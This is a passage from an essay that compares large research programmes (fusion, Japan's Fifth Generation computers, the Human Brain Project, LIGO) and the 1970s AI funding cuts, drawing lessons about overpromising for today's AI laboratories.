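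This measure shows how close the physics is to working, but it doesn't predict when engineers will finish a machine or what its electricity will cost. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, was supposed to start up in 2016 and cost about €5 billion. In 2024, its managers announced that research would begin in 2034 and full fusion experiments in 2039, and added about €5 billion to a cost already around €20 billion.

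The National Ignition Facility in California, a $3.5 billion laser built mainly for nuclear weapons research, missed its 2012 target for getting more energy out of a fuel capsule than the laser put in. It succeeded in December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser energy produced 3.15 megajoules. By April 2025 its record was 8.6 megajoules. But the laser uses about 300 megajoules of electricity per shot, so even the record shot produced less than 3% as much energy as the laser used. Reports of a "net energy gain" were accurate about the capsule, but many readers probably thought they described a whole power station. Private fusion companies had raised almost $10 billion by mid-2025, but nobody has yet supplied a grid with electricity from fusion.

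It is a little unfair to laugh at all the missed dates for fusion power, because people remembered the dates and forgot that they depended on funding. In 1976, American planners published several schedules for a demonstration fusion plant, each with its own budget. The most expensive led to a plant in about 1990, and the cheapest might never have led to one. By the 1990s, American spending was below even the cheapest plan.

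Fusion research has also produced better superconducting magnets and much knowledge about very hot gases. As with LIGO, few sponsors would have paid for the whole programme for these results alone.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer. According to *Aim of the Project*, the designers thought that future computers would mainly draw logical conclusions from stores of knowledge. They planned a prototype with many processors working in parallel. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the cost as ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and says the project employed around 100 young engineers.

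The engineers on Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project knew how to start, since programming languages based on logic already existed. They planned three stages, lasting three, four and three years. Their target was a prototype that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second, compared with about 100,000 for an ordinary workstation. Many people outside Japan expected far more, including computers that would hold conversations, translate and reason like experts. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, complains that the public mistook this long-term vision for the project's targets. But the project was known outside the field largely because of that vision, so its organisers bear some responsibility for the confusion.

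Bibel praised the machines for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing hardware and software, and that parallel processing brought enormous gains. He judged that their economic impact in 1992 was "probably close to zero", though he thought it might become enormous in the long run. It did not, because ordinary chips improved so quickly that few customers had reason to buy special machines for logic, and today's AI came from neural networks. The project had followed roughly the route McCarthy recommended, with far more money than he ever had.

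Supporters found other benefits. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, considered the planning process the most valuable part, because it brought together experts from all over Japan and collected the best information from abroad. According to a New York Times report from June 1992, reproduced by Watkins, the project trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science. If it trained 1,000, it cost about $417,000 per engineer, and a government that wanted trained engineers could surely have trained them for less at its universities.

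### The Human Brain Project

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said he could simulate the human brain, with its 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, on a supercomputer. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, according to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*. In 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project as one of two flagship research projects, each meant to receive about €1 billion over a decade.

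The grant proposal was more careful than the talk. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) quotes its plan to build computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately" emulate what the brain can do. Markram had already simulated a small part of a rat's brain, so he had some idea of how to build a larger model, but his plan for learning from it was much weaker. Critics pointed out that someone who copied a computer atom by atom would still know very little about its software.

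On July 7, 2014, more than 150 neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter that later gathered more than 800 signatures. The *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014) calls the goal of understanding the brain "noble" and worth a large investment. But the signatories wrote that the project's approach was too narrow, and that its leaders had just removed an entire area of neuroscience and 18 laboratories with it. They asked for a transparent review and threatened a boycott. If they didn't get the review, they wanted the project's money, about €100 million a year from the Commission and national governments, to go to individual researchers with their own ideas.

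A committee of 27 scientists reviewed the dispute and, with two dissenters, sided with the critics on almost every point. In March 2015 it reported that the project was "overly ambitious" about simulating the whole brain and about the health benefits (World Economic Forum, *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project*, 2015). Markram and two colleagues lost control of the project, which turned increasingly towards tools and data that other scientists could use.

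The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that it received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. Its researchers had mapped about 200 brain regions and were testing in 356 patients whether personalised models could guide epilepsy surgery. Their map of one part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, contains about 5 million neurons, while the whole brain has about 17,000 times as many. The project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* counts 3,137 publications and 92 patents filed.

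Pipa and colleagues are enthusiastic about EBRAINS, the online research platform the project left behind, and report that the project exceeded nine of its fifteen performance targets. The targets it beat most clearly were for the number of institutions using or contributing to the platform. These are sensible measures of a platform, but they don't measure progress towards simulating a brain. McCarthy would have recognised this as a field adopting an easier goal. The easier goal was probably the better one here, and even some of the project's critics had supported it all along.

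Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, doubts that the Human Brain Project would have been funded without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". He may be right, since the EU was looking for ideas that could justify €1 billion each. But the American BRAIN Initiative, announced the same year, also won large sums. After early criticism, its organisers had a panel of 15 experts spend a year defining its aims with the help of public workshops. The panel settled on better instruments for measuring and stimulating the brain. LIGO also won funding with a candid proposal. Exaggeration may help in some competitions, but scientists can evidently get money for very ambitious work without it.

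### The four programmes compared

| | Credible line of attack at the start? | Stages with a chance to stop? | Measurable progress? | Did public claims match the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIGO | Yes, by the time of the 1989 proposal | Yes, with separate approval for the advanced detector | Yes, sensitivity | Yes on the chance of detection, no on cost |
| Fusion | Yes for the physics, much less for a power station | Partly, but ITER is hard to stop once begun | Yes for the physics, less for the engineering | Often not, especially on dates |
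| Fifth Generation | Yes for logic machines, no for humanlike conversation | Three stages, but the project ran its full course | Yes, but speed was a poor guide to usefulness | Yes for the technical targets, no for the wider vision |
| Human Brain Project | Yes for maps and tools, no for the whole brain | Four funding phases, and a review that changed its course | Yes for the tools, hardly for the simulation | No at first, better after 2015 |

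A research programme needs more than a number to improve, since both LIGO and the Fifth Generation project had one. LIGO's was useful because physicists had a theory that connected sensitivity to the number of gravitational waves they could expect to detect, whereas nobody had a theory that connected the Fifth Generation project's logical inferences per second to understanding a conversation. AI laboratories are somewhere in between, because better text prediction has usually brought broader abilities, but nobody can calculate how much better a model must get before it can do a particular job.

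Reviews were useful even when nobody stopped the work. In the mid-1990s, experts closely examined the plans for LIGO, and AIP reported that LIGO's new managers had so far met every milestone. The Human Brain Project changed course only after scientists threatened to boycott it, which suggests that its official reviewers had been too lenient.

### The Lighthill report and the AI funding cuts

AI's promises came into dispute in 1973. The mathematician James Lighthill had assessed the field for Britain's Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's academic research. He approved of practical automation and computer models of the brain, but was much harsher about the work meant to connect them, especially general-purpose robots. He wrote that discoveries had not "produced the major impact that was then promised" in any part of the field.

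Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in possibilities as problems get larger. A program with 10 options at each step must choose among 100,000 five-step plans, but 10²⁰ twenty-step plans. Methods that worked in a blocks world could therefore be useless in a real kitchen. McCarthy, who debated Lighthill on BBC television, thought Lighthill had overlooked the field's central aim, which was to study intelligent problem-solving as a subject in its own right. McCarthy had a point, and Lighthill was right about the methods of 1973, but the limits of those methods were weak evidence about what later researchers would find.

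The council then cut its support, and British AI research continued at only a few universities, including Edinburgh. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA, which had paid for much of the early work, also reduced its funding in the mid-1970s.

The roboticist Hans Moravec blamed the American cuts partly on his colleagues, who he said had been caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration" in their promises to DARPA. Herbert Simon's forecast that machines would do any human work by 1985 probably did some harm too. But historians have found other causes. Jon Agar argued in *What is science for?* (2020) that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, and that the council had steered his supposedly independent report from the beginning. In America, Congress had told the military in 1969 to pay only for research with a direct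 military use, which threatened a lot of basic science whether or not anyone had exaggerated. Thomas Haigh even argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023) that the field as a whole didn't shrink, because the American research community kept growing through the 1970s.

Inflated claims therefore probably contributed to the cuts, especially in Britain, where Lighthill explicitly judged the field by its promises. They also gave an easy argument to officials who wanted to cut the field for other reasons.

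Ten years later, different large promises brought funding back. Alarmed by the Fifth Generation project, Britain started the £350 million Alvey programme in 1983, which funded AI research again, and the United States began a large military computing programme the same year. Exaggeration can therefore attract money, at least for a while, and the people who benefit may not be the ones who suffer later. A British student who lost her funding in 1973 had probably made no such promises herself. Young researchers could lose theirs in the same way if AI laboratories' current claims turn out to be wrong. Yves Frégnac, a member of the Human Brain Project, has warned that neuroscience could have its own version of the AI winter.

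### The long shots nobody remembers

Four well-known programmes are a poor basis for a general rule, because people write histories of great successes and public failures and forget most other projects.

Gravitational-wave research also includes a less well-known failure. After physicists rejected Weber's signals, many of them kept his basic design and cooled the cylinders to very low temperatures to reduce noise. Saulson describes how Richard Isaacson, the NSF official who did so much for LIGO, also supported these detectors and insisted on high scientific standards. Their builders understood the technology and could measure how much it was improving. But they were mainly hoping for a star to explode in our own galaxy, which happens perhaps once or a few times a century, and to produce waves as strong as anyone thought plausible. They never made a confirmed detection, so LIGO's success doesn't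 show that patient funding and careful measurement are enough.

None of the four programmes was frightening, either. LIGO's opponents thought it would waste money, and finding gravitational waves ten years earlier would have endangered nobody. When a fusion reactor goes wrong, the fuel cools and the reaction stops. Markram suggested that his simulated brain might be conscious, but his critics worried about the budget and the science. The sponsors could therefore treat success as good news whenever it came. Succeeding at AGI before anyone knows how to control it could be worse than failing. A laboratory could do as well as LIGO on all four questions in the table without making that outcome any less likely.
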